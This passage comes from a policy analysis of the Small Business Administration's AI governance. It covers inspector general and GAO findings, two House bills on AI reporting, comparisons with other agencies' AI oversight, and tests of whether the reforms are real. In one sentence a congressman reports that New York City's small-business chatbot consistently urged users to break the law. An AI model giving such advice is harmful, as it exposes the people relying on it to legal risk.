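Those two months could matter if OMB moved the deadline for the 2027 lists from early December to late January, as it did for the 2025 lists. The new deadline would then fall within the statutory period on one reading and outside it on the other.

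The lists will not automatically end when the statutory duty does, because OMB's 2025 instructions also cite Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21, and OMB's guidance has no end date. However, a president can revoke the order and OMB can withdraw its guidance without a vote in Congress. The current administration seems unlikely to do either, since President Trump signed the order in 2020 and OMB kept the lists when it rewrote its rules in 2025, but a later administration might.

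H.R. 8881 does not depend on OMB's guidance or the 2022 act, so the SBA would still have to report to the committees if the government stopped requiring lists. H.R. 8664 offers less protection because it refers to the 2022 act and to M-25-21 "or any successor administrative memorandum or guidance." That wording would cover a replacement for M-25-21, but if the act expired and OMB withdrew its guidance without replacing it, the SBA could have procedures for publishing a list without any duty to publish one.

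Congress could protect the public list by extending the period in the 2022 act. That would help people outside Congress more than either bill would, and it would apply to other agencies too.

### What members said about H.R. 8881

The House Small Business Committee approved H.R. 8881 on 20 May 2026, one day after Finstad introduced it. The committee's *Notice of Markup* (2026), dated 18 May, had listed the bill among nine measures that members would debate and vote on at the 20 May meeting. The notice gave the bill's title without a number because Finstad had not yet introduced it.

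At the meeting, Finstad called the bill a "commonsense oversight measure" that would not require the SBA to use AI or prevent it from innovating. Latimer said AI brought possible benefits and risks, including questions about accuracy and data privacy that concerned both parties. FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA* linked the vote to GAO's findings from earlier that month.

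The full House considered the bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure for measures with broad support. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Three members spoke, all in favour.

Williams emphasised the benefits of AI, saying it could help the SBA spot suspicious activity and improper payments if the agency used it responsibly and transparently. FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA's hand on AI reporting* noted that he linked the bill to the wider government effort against fraud.

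Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, cited New York City's AI chatbot as a warning. The city launched it in 2023 to answer small businesses' questions about running a firm and following the rules. Olszewski said journalists found that it consistently urged users to break the law, and that the mayor later closed it and called it "unusable." The House committee had written to the White House budget office to ask for safeguards on any similar federal service.

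None of the three speakers mentioned GAO's report, the missing lists or the loan-fraud pilot. The debate took place three months before the OIG published its advisory, so members did not have its findings. They were largely voting for the general idea that Congress should know how the SBA uses AI.

### Would another report make a difference?

The SBA failed to publish its lists, and it might also fail to send the reports that H.R. 8881 would require. The bill would not require the agency to ask every office about AI or to name someone to publish the list, and it provides no money for staff. If officials wrote the report from an incomplete list, such as the one that left out the fraud pilot, the committees would get an incomplete report.

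Supporters can reply that a statutory duty owed directly to the committees is harder to ignore. Putting the duty in statute is not very reassuring, since Congress did the same with the lists in 2022 and the SBA published nothing for more than three years.

Requiring the SBA to report directly to the committees is more promising. The 2022 act requires OMB to make agencies keep lists and provides for OMB to brief three other committees on related work. It does not require the SBA to send anything to the small business committees. After the SBA failed to publish its 2024 list, the public had no account from GAO of what had gone wrong until May 2026. Under H.R. 8881, committee staff would know when the report was due and would have a briefing to schedule. They would quickly notice if the report was missing, and the committees could call the administrator to a hearing.

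The briefing may be more useful than the report. Committee staff could ask what happens after the fraud model flags a loan, or how often reviewers reject its flags, and vague answers would be harder to give in person. The committees can already request a briefing like this, but the bill would require one every year, even when they were paying little attention to the SBA's AI.

H.R. 8881 would add a yearly AI report to the Small Business Act, in the U.S. Code section titled *Reporting requirements and agency cooperation*. Congress has dropped similar reporting requirements before. The subsection the bill would fill has been empty since 1995, when Congress repealed a provision on surveys and reports about what harms small businesses. Three other annual reporting duties in the same section ended in 2000. Even if the AI report lasted, it could become a routine document that few people read.

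The closest precedent is the *SBA Cyber Awareness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2022), which added a requirement for a yearly cybersecurity report to the same section. The report to Congress must include a strategy for improving the SBA's security and an account of any incidents. The OIG still found serious weaknesses in the agency's security in 2026, though the reports may have prevented worse problems. The law does not require the SBA to publish the reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they arrive on time or are useful.

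H.R. 8881 still seems worth passing, because reporting on a few AI uses would take little work if the SBA already had a complete list. The procedures GAO recommended would make such a list more likely. H.R. 8664 addresses the cause of the SBA's failures more directly, but it would add little if the agency carries out GAO's recommendation as it has promised.

### If the bills run out of time

Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. If H.R. 8881 lapses in January, its House vote will no longer count. A member would have to reintroduce it, and both chambers would have to pass it. H.R. 8664, which has made much less progress, would also have to start again.

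H.R. 8881 still has a chance of becoming law. The Senate can pass a small bill quickly if no senator objects, or Congress can attach it to a larger one, as it did when it added the Advancing American AI Act to the annual defence bill. The SBA Cyber Awareness Act became law on 21 December 2022, 13 days before that Congress ended. But the House passed two other bills in January 2026 that would have the SBA help small businesses learn about AI, and both were still waiting in the Senate in July, according to Legis1.

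If the president signed H.R. 8881 on 31 December 2026, the SBA's first report would be due on 31 March 2027. If the bill lapsed, the House could probably pass a new version quickly, since it took only five weeks to pass this one in 2026. The main delay would be in the Senate. The statutory duty to publish a list would expire about a year after the new Congress began.

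## Are other federal agencies further ahead?

By the end of October 2025, most agencies had published the AI strategy and compliance plan that OMB requires, while the SBA had finished neither by September 2026. But auditors found serious gaps at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Department of Agriculture, which both use far more AI than the SBA. The SBA is unusual because it lacked almost everything required, even though it had only a handful of known pilots to manage.

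### The government-wide figures

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41 agencies that listed AI uses for 2025, up from 21 for 2023. The 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in total. Nine agencies, probably including the SBA, were reporting uses for the first time.

| Agency size | Staff | Agencies in 2025 | Average uses, 2024 | Average uses, 2025 |
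|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than 15,000 | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize | 1,000 to 14,999 | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small | Under 1,000 | 11 | 4 | 5 |

With several thousand staff, the SBA is a midsize agency, but its seven listed AI uses are closer to the average for a small one. That may not be unusual, since a few midsize agencies with many uses could be raising the group's average.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives almost the same number of uses but counts 56 agencies, 15 more. Some of those 15 may have sent OMB only a list of everyday commercial tools, or a statement that they had no AI.

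Neither total shows how many agencies met the 28 January deadline for publishing their lists. The Federal Reserve had posted both of its 2025 lists by 6 February, at most nine days after the deadline (*AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026). The SBA took about five weeks longer.

The timing of the strategies and compliance plans is also known only roughly. Agencies published most of them in September and October 2025, according to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026). The deadline was 30 September, so some were probably a few weeks late, compared with almost a year for the SBA.

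Agencies classed 445 of their 2025 AI uses, or about 12%, as high-impact. There seems to be no public count of how many agencies had the required safeguards in place by April 2026. The closest evidence is Brookings' finding that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The public could therefore check very few of these uses. Those with missing information weren't necessarily unsafe, because an agency could have tested a model properly and left the box blank.

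### The IRS had rules but few records

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, published an audit of the agency's AI on the same day as the SBA advisory. Targeted News Service lists it as report 2026-208-059, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*.

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO. It kept 65 of them off its public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. So although the IRS reports its AI uses, the public can see 61 of them, slightly less than half. FedScoop later found the same number for the IRS in the Treasury Department's published list.

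IRS managers and data scientists told TIGTA auditors that staff had checked whether the data behind high-impact models was accurate and suitable. But only one of five cases had documents describing the tests, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS officials acknowledged that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made improving them a priority.

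Five cases is a small number, and the staff may well have done the checks, but nobody can repeat or verify a test without a record of it. The SBA had the same problem with its 2024 list of AI uses after the people who compiled it left.

The IRS told TIGTA that it had since adopted standard procedures for checking data. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

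On paper, the IRS is well ahead of the SBA. The IRS governance policy requires independent reviews of all high-impact uses. It also lets a senior AI official certify pilots and overrule a colleague who decides that a presumed high-impact use isn't one. A similar policy at the SBA would have required someone to rule on the loan-fraud pilot. TIGTA could examine the records of high-impact uses only because the IRS had identified some. The SBA had no process for identifying them.

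GAO found in March 2026 that the IRS's internal list was incomplete, that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools, and that it had no plan to find them.

### Agriculture put AI into use first

The Department of Agriculture uses AI to spot supply chain risks, estimate corn and soybean yields, and make recommendations during permitting, according to GovExec's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026). In May 2026, the department's inspector general found that USDA had put adoption ahead of cybersecurity and governance (USDA OIG, 2026).

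The trade publication MeriTalk reported that 73 of 82 AI uses in operation had no security authorisation to operate. Two of the other nine lacked required security documents, leaving seven, or about 9%, with both the authorisation and the documents.

Agriculture had also missed OMB's December 2025 deadline for a generative AI policy and the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, so the SBA was not the only agency without rules for chatbots. Agriculture's security problem looks worse than anything auditors have documented in the SBA's seven listed pilots.

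The Department of Agriculture adopted AI faster than it could govern it. The SBA also fell behind on governance, though it had much less AI to oversee.

The Agriculture Department's list of AI uses depended on offices reporting their own tools once a year. The auditors could not confirm that the list was complete and warned about "shadow AI", tools that staff use without the department's knowledge. The SBA's 2024 reporting form had the same weakness. Agriculture plans to update its list continuously and require risk assessments and security reviews before approving a tool. Linking the list to approvals would probably work better than another yearly survey, because an office that wants a tool approved has a reason to report it. The department aimed to finish its reforms between June and December 2026.

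### Audits of other agencies

Even the Department of Defense has struggled to staff its oversight of AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. In October GAO recommended that the department define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum where officials discuss responsible AI, while the SBA's OIG made the more basic request that a board meet at all.

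The Department of Energy's inspector general warned in December 2025 that the agency had no department-wide framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported. The Veterans Affairs inspector general found that the veterans' health service, where an AI mistake could injure a patient, had no formal way to track or resolve risks from generative AI, according to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*.

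The Department of Homeland Security did better. In early 2025 its inspector general praised it for appointing a chief AI officer, reviewing its component agencies' uses of AI and setting up several working groups. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) noted that the same report named 20 areas for improvement. The SBA received six recommendations, but the counts don't show which agency is better run, because an inspector general can write many detailed recommendations about an existing system and may need only one to say that a board should start meeting.

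### What a working review looks like

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing and shared technology, is probably the best model for the SBA. Like the SBA, it is a midsize agency with an administrator and a deputy administrator. According to Langevin, the deputy administrator leads GSA's EDGE Board with the chief data officer, who is also the chief AI officer. The board includes senior leaders from across the agency and reports to the administrator.

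The SBA could copy most of GSA's process. An AI safety team at GSA reviews uses that might be high-impact and works out how to meet OMB's rules. An office that wants a waiver from a safeguard must apply to both the chief AI officer and the board.

NASA, a much larger agency than the SBA, has described what its reviews decided. It completed an impact assessment for every AI use on its list, spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop. NASA initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but concluded after "thorough assessment" that they did not meet the criteria. It had one high-impact use at the time.

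Outsiders can't easily tell whether NASA was right about those three uses, and any agency has an interest in deciding that the stricter rules don't apply to it. But NASA assessed the uses before making that decision, while the SBA's managers appear to have made it for the loan-fraud pilot without any formal process.

### Many agencies read "high-impact" narrowly

The SBA managers' view of the fraud pilot is less unusual than the OIG's criticism might suggest. Agencies reported 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that officials decided were not, about one for every four they classed as high-impact.

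Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that many of those agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow." Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category. Nine were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies gave the "principal basis" argument for more than half of the 32.

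OPM has encouraged a narrow reading of "high-impact" in federal hiring. In August 2026 it advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The SBA's managers could fairly say the same of a tool that helps an investigator choose files.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, prefers the simpler test of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The loan-fraud pilot would very likely meet that test if its flags influenced which borrowers the SBA suspended. But the test would also cover many harmless tools, such as software that sorts documents for a reviewer.

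Other agencies reported their 110 decisions, so researchers could count them and question the reasoning, but the SBA left its pilot off the list. None of this shows whether the SBA's managers were right.

### What sets the SBA apart

| Agency | Known AI uses | What it had | What auditors found missing or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Seven listed pilots or pre-pilots, plus the fraud pilot | A chief AI officer and a first public list | An active board, a strategy, a generative AI policy, a complete list and a process for identifying high-impact AI |
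| IRS | 126 active | A governance policy and identified high-impact uses | Testing records for four of five cases, a complete list and a workforce plan |
| Agriculture | 82 in operation | A chief AI officer and a list | Security approval for 73 uses, a generative AI policy and safeguards for high-impact AI |
| Defense | 378 reported | An oversight office and a forum for responsible AI | Defined roles for the forum and enough staff |

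Incomplete lists, late safeguards and a shortage of skilled staff are common among federal agencies. The SBA has no generative AI policy, and Agriculture has a similar gap. The rules probably contribute to these failures, because they give each agency a lot of work and leave it to design its own procedures.

The SBA's board and strategy are harder to excuse. The other audits describe weak or understaffed oversight, but the SBA's AI board had never met. The SBA was also late in publishing any list. Langevin cites a 2023 study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required list despite demonstrably using machine learning, so the SBA was fairly typical then. By early 2026 many of the others had caught up, which makes its lateness stand out more.

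Size explains some of the gap. Langevin argues that smaller agencies struggle because they have fewer technical staff and often give the chief AI officer another job. But the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., published a compliance plan despite its limited resources. Its AI governance body was still working out its procedures, but the public could at least see from the plan what was unfinished.

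### More reporting can look like worse management

An agency that reports more AI gives auditors and journalists more to criticise. In the years when the SBA mistakenly reported no AI, a ranking of agencies by number of reported risky uses would have placed it among the safest.

Increases are just as hard to interpret. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but Dooren said its actual use had not changed much. The agency had started including research projects it previously left out.

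The share of uses that an agency calls high-impact is a poor measure too. Most of the government's high-impact uses are at Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled very few despite listing the most uses overall. A low share can mean that an agency avoids sensitive uses or that it reads the definition narrowly.

Percentages can also mislead. If the SBA had one high-impact pilot and no safeguards for it, its failure rate would be 100%, compared with 80% for testing records at the IRS. It would be fairer to compare how many people each tool could affect, but a list of AI uses does not show this. A single model that checks millions of pandemic loans could matter more to the public than dozens of tools that sort help desk tickets.

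## What would show that the recommendations have been carried out?

The best evidence would be records of the SBA using its new rules, such as board minutes showing a decision to change or stop a pilot, or a listed AI use that someone found outside the IT office. A charter or a reporting form would be weaker evidence, because the SBA could write one without ever using it.

Bracken reported no target dates for the six AI recommendations, and it is unclear whether the SBA has convened its board or published a strategy since September. The agency's record on computer security suggests it can fix a specific problem but struggles to keep up routine work when staff or priorities change.

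### What the OIG accepts as proof

The OIG has said it will close the AI recommendations when managers share evidence that they have acted. Its usual practice gives some idea of what that evidence might be. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act Evaluation Report*, published in May 2026, the OIG stated what it would need to close each of 17 security recommendations.

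The OIG's standards of evidence varied a lot. To close one recommendation, the SBA only had to show that it had updated a policy to define the word "annual." To close another, it had to show that officials had completed their security assessments within the fiscal year. For a recommendation on training, the OIG wanted evidence of the training and evidence that officials had approved users' access before granting it.

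The OIG sometimes relies on testing as well as documents, and it can accept a fix that differs from the one it first proposed. For example, it closed an older recommendation on secure logins after auditors found that the SBA had alternative protections for staff without an identity card.

As written, four of the six AI recommendations require only documents: the strategy and compliance plans, the process for updating related policies, the generative AI policy, and the process for identifying high-impact AI. The SBA must also bring officials together for the board and follow its new process for the list of AI uses. The OIG could still ask for more than documents on the other four, as it did with the training.

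### Evidence for each AI recommendation

The tests in this table are analysis that draws on OMB's rules and the SBA's past problems. They are not the OIG's own criteria.

| Recommendation | What would only look like compliance | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance board | A finished charter, or one meeting to approve it | Signed minutes of several meetings, with decisions that staff then carried out |
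| Strategy and compliance plans | Published text that could describe any agency | Named projects, responsible officials and dates that the SBA goes on to meet |
| Related policies | A timetable for reviewing them | Dated reviews that changed a policy before it expired |
| Generative AI policy | A file on the internal website | Staff who know the rules, and records of how managers handled breaches |
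| List of AI uses | A new form | The fraud pilot, other uses from outside the IT office, and entries for projects that ended |
| High-impact AI | A questionnaire with "no" in every box | Written decisions with reasons, checked by someone outside the project |

A reviewer could check whether the board is overseeing projects by following one pilot through the board's minutes. Suppose the board told the fraud team in January to find out how many honest borrowers the model flags. The March minutes should contain that number and a decision about what to do next. If they record only that members "received an update," the board isn't overseeing the pilot. A working board might never reject a project, because staff may drop poor proposals before they reach it, but over a year it would probably attach conditions to at least one.

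The strategy is easier for the public to check because OMB requires the SBA to publish it. A reader could compare it with the list of AI uses. If fraud detection is a priority in the strategy but the list contains no fraud model, at least one of the two documents is wrong.

For the generative AI policy, a reviewer could ask ten loan officers whether they may paste a borrower's tax return into a chatbot. If their answers differ, at least some of them do not know the policy. A record of no breaches could mean either that staff were careful or that nobody was checking.

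The policy review process should specify an owner and the next review date for each AI policy. Requiring only "periodic review" would invite the kind of confusion described in the May security report. Officials said one system was on a three-year assessment cycle, although the SBA's procedures required an assessment every year.

#### Testing whether the list is complete

The minimum test of the SBA's list is whether it includes the loan-fraud pilot, because the OIG has already found that pilot. A stronger test would be to search for AI uses that nobody has reported.

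Suppose SBA offices report 20 AI uses on a new form. A reviewer then searches contracts and software licences without looking at the form, and finds ten uses, eight of which the offices had reported. The offices seem to have reported about 80% of their uses, which implies about 25 in total. The reviewer has found two of the roughly five unreported uses, so about three are probably still unknown.

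This estimate would be rough because the numbers are so small. It would also be too optimistic if both searches missed the same kind of use, such as staff using a free chatbot that appears in no contract. But the OIG would still learn more from it than from the form alone.

GAO separately recommended written procedures and records of key decisions. Under federal standards for internal control, these documents should explain who performs and reviews each task, when, where and why. A new employee should be able to use them to produce next year's list and explain why the SBA left something off this year's.

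#### Testing the high-impact process

The fraud pilot is also the obvious first case for the high-impact process. The SBA could show progress even if it still concludes that the pilot is not high-impact. A written explanation of what investigators rely on, supported by a sample of case files, would be better evidence than a new "high-impact" label without safeguards. Outsiders could see some of this evidence, because OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision that a presumed high-impact use does not qualify.

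A reviewer could also ask two officials to classify the same five project descriptions independently. If they disagreed about three, that would show that the classification depends too much on who fills in the form.

### What has happened since September 2026?

The clearest development since the advisory concerns computer security rather than AI. FedScoop's *After gap in cyber risk tracking, SBA tells OIG it has replacement* (2026) reported that the OIG's November evaluation found the SBA had dropped its planned system for tracking security risks. The agency now intends to use one from ServiceNow.

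If the replacement holds a record of every system the SBA has authorised, staff could also compare that record with the list of AI uses and investigate any mismatch. The comparison would not catch a tool that staff use without authorisation.

GAO listed its recommendation as open in May 2026, and it is unclear whether that has changed. The SBA had to send Congress a written statement by 31 October on what it had done or planned to do about the recommendation. If the congressional committees released that statement, the public could see whether the agency had assigned the work to anyone.

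The SBA's next list of AI uses will be an early public test. The agency expanded its work with Palantir in July, as Smith reported, so leaving the fraud project off the 2026 list would be very hard to justify. The 2025 lists were due in late January, so the next ones may appear around the same time of year.

### The OIG's warnings in December 2025

The SBA had nine months' notice before the advisory that the OIG was concerned about its AI governance. SBA OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Small Business Administration* (2025), published on 18 December 2025, included AI under IT risks, one of five main challenges facing the agency.

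The OIG wrote then that the SBA's IT leaders must consistently identify and classify AI uses. It also discussed the strategy, internal policies and generative AI policy that OMB wanted. It had therefore touched on the subjects of five of its six later recommendations. The sixth concerns the board, which managers said they had already formed.

The OIG also noted that AI tools can be expensive to maintain, especially as security threats change, and that some companies had cancelled or postponed generative AI projects for this reason. A careful board would therefore ask what a pilot would cost after the trial and who would pay.

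According to the OIG, the SBA had no reported AI uses as of November 2025, but the agency later listed projects that had begun that June and September. Managers may have thought that early pilots did not count, or the IT office may not have collected the information yet. Either explanation supports the OIG's recommendation for a process that staff follow.

The December report warned about risks but did not find that the SBA had failed. The OIG said that calling something a top challenge does not necessarily mean an agency has neglected it. Even so, the SBA could have dealt with the simplest items, such as replacing its expired generative AI policy, before the OIG returned to the subject.

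### What the security evaluation says about the SBA's capacity

The May security report is the most detailed evidence of how the SBA handles this kind of work. The auditors rated ten areas on a five-point scale, in which level 4 counts as effective:

| Level | Meaning | SBA areas at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informal or reactive | 0 |
| 2 | The agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently | 6 |
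| 3 | The agency follows its policies consistently but does not measure well whether they work | 3 |
| 4 | The agency measures results and uses them to improve | 0 |
| 5 | The practices are fully established and regularly updated | 1 |

Nine of the ten areas were below the effective level. The six areas at level 2 are the most relevant to AI, because the SBA could finish every document the OIG wants and still be at level 2.

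One of the oldest open recommendations dates from April 2022, when the OIG told the SBA to test its continuity plan, which covers how the agency would keep working in an emergency, every year. The recommendation was still open in May 2026, and the auditors found that the SBA had last exercised the plan in 2021. Officials had intended to take part in an exercise and update the plan by the end of May 2025, but they could not provide documents showing that they had done both before the auditors finished their work. Such an exercise mostly requires senior people to set aside time.

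Officials repeatedly blamed changes in staffing or priorities. They had not completed an inventory of the agency's data because staff had moved to other work. Some agreements on secure connections with outside systems expired for the same reason. The agency also fell behind on fixing known weaknesses and on annual reviews of security plans as managers shifted resources elsewhere.

The SBA similarly lost track of its 2024 list of AI uses when the people responsible left. Better written procedures would help, but only if the agency also reassigns the work when someone changes jobs.

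The OIG submitted the security findings to the government's reporting system in August 2025, nine months before it published them. They are still a reasonable guide to the SBA's habits, but they don't reliably show its exact condition in late 2026.

### Target dates and the cancelled risk system

The SBA agreed with all 17 security recommendations in the May report but gave target dates for only four. Those four were all due on 1 June 2026, less than two weeks after the report came out. The OIG planned to meet managers to discuss dates for the other 13.

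All of those four commitments except the update to define "annual" depended at least partly on the risk-tracking system that the SBA later cancelled. So although a target date for an AI recommendation would be useful, it would not be strong evidence that the work was on track.

The SBA had been without an automated system for tracking risks across the agency since December 2024. It began to install one, stopped when it found critical problems, and then told the OIG it would finish by June. By November 2026, the agency had gone almost two years without a system.

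The SBA may have been right to cancel the system, since a bad tool can be worse than a delay, but its reasons are unclear. It is more worrying that security assessments fell behind in the meantime. The agency shouldn't wait for new software to track its uses of AI, since a well-kept spreadsheet could track a few dozen.

### Turnover and technical staff

Hartley Caldwell, whom FedScoop described as a former financial technology and IT executive, became chief information officer after several quick changes in the post.

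Turnover explains the delays of 2025 better than those of 2026. The SBA had appointed a new chief AI officer, presumably Caldwell, by August 2025, about four months before the generative AI policy was due and more than a year before the advisory. Douglas Robertson, the deputy chief information officer, responded to both the September advisory and the November security report, so the IT office also has some continuity below Caldwell.

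The shortage of AI specialists is a more lasting problem. GAO had previously reported that it was severe across the federal workforce. GAO also cited research suggesting that leaders without technical knowledge may set poor goals for AI projects or choose the wrong measures of success. SBA officials mentioned cost and budget limits. Officials at another agency told GAO that they had built an AI tool for market research but could not afford to maintain it.

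These barriers affect some recommendations more than others. The SBA can hold a board meeting or ask its lending offices what software they use without a data scientist, but it needs technical help to judge whether a fraud model's test results are meaningful. Without that help, the board could approve a bad model even if it documented its meetings properly.

### Evidence that the SBA can improve

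The SBA's security record also has strengths, including a top rating for incident response (how it handles cyberattacks and other security failures) and recent progress in contingency planning. An earlier review, SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2024 Federal Information Security Modernization Act*, concluded that the agency had "generally responded" to weaknesses auditors had identified.

The SBA's handling of a small problem, staff logging in without an identity card, may be the best example for AI. The agency wrote a clear rule, made someone responsible for it and followed it. In May the OIG recommended that the SBA improve how it manages exemptions for these staff. Managers replied that they had limited exemptions to new employees for two weeks, or four with approval from the chief information security officer. In November the OIG credited the SBA with handling the exemptions consistently.

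Its financial controls have improved too. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, SBA OIG said the agency had fixed two material weaknesses (flaws serious enough that major errors or fraud could go undetected) and reduced another to a less serious category. One of the fixed weaknesses concerned general IT controls, which is encouraging for a programme that depends on the IT office.

However, four material weaknesses remained. For the sixth year in a row, the auditors also declined to give an opinion on the SBA's financial statements, because they could not get enough information to tell whether the statements were accurate. The SBA seems able to repair individual controls faster than it can produce reliable agency-wide records, and a complete list of AI uses would be one of those records.

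### The backlog and the OIG's own capacity

The SBA had 174 open OIG recommendations at the end of 2025 (SBA OIG, 2026), up from 173 six months earlier (SBA OIG, *Open Recommendations*). It was closing recommendations about as fast as the OIG issued new ones.

The six AI recommendations add little to that total, so the backlog alone would be a weak excuse for further delay. The OIG also issued fewer recommendations, down from 52 in the six months ending in September 2025 to 13 in the next six, which may have given the SBA a chance to catch up.

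The OIG may have less time to check the SBA's evidence. Legis1 reported that the OIG's staff would fall 27%, from 211 in 2024 to a projected 154 in fiscal year 2027. Reading a new policy takes much less time than testing whether lending staff follow it, so auditors in a smaller office may be tempted to rely on documents.

The recommendations on the strategy and the generative AI policy will probably close first, because the SBA has to finish each document only once. The board and the list need repeated work, and a reviewer would need about a year of minutes and updates to judge them properly. If the OIG closes the board and list recommendations sooner than that, a later verification inspection to check what happened after closure would be well worth the staff time.
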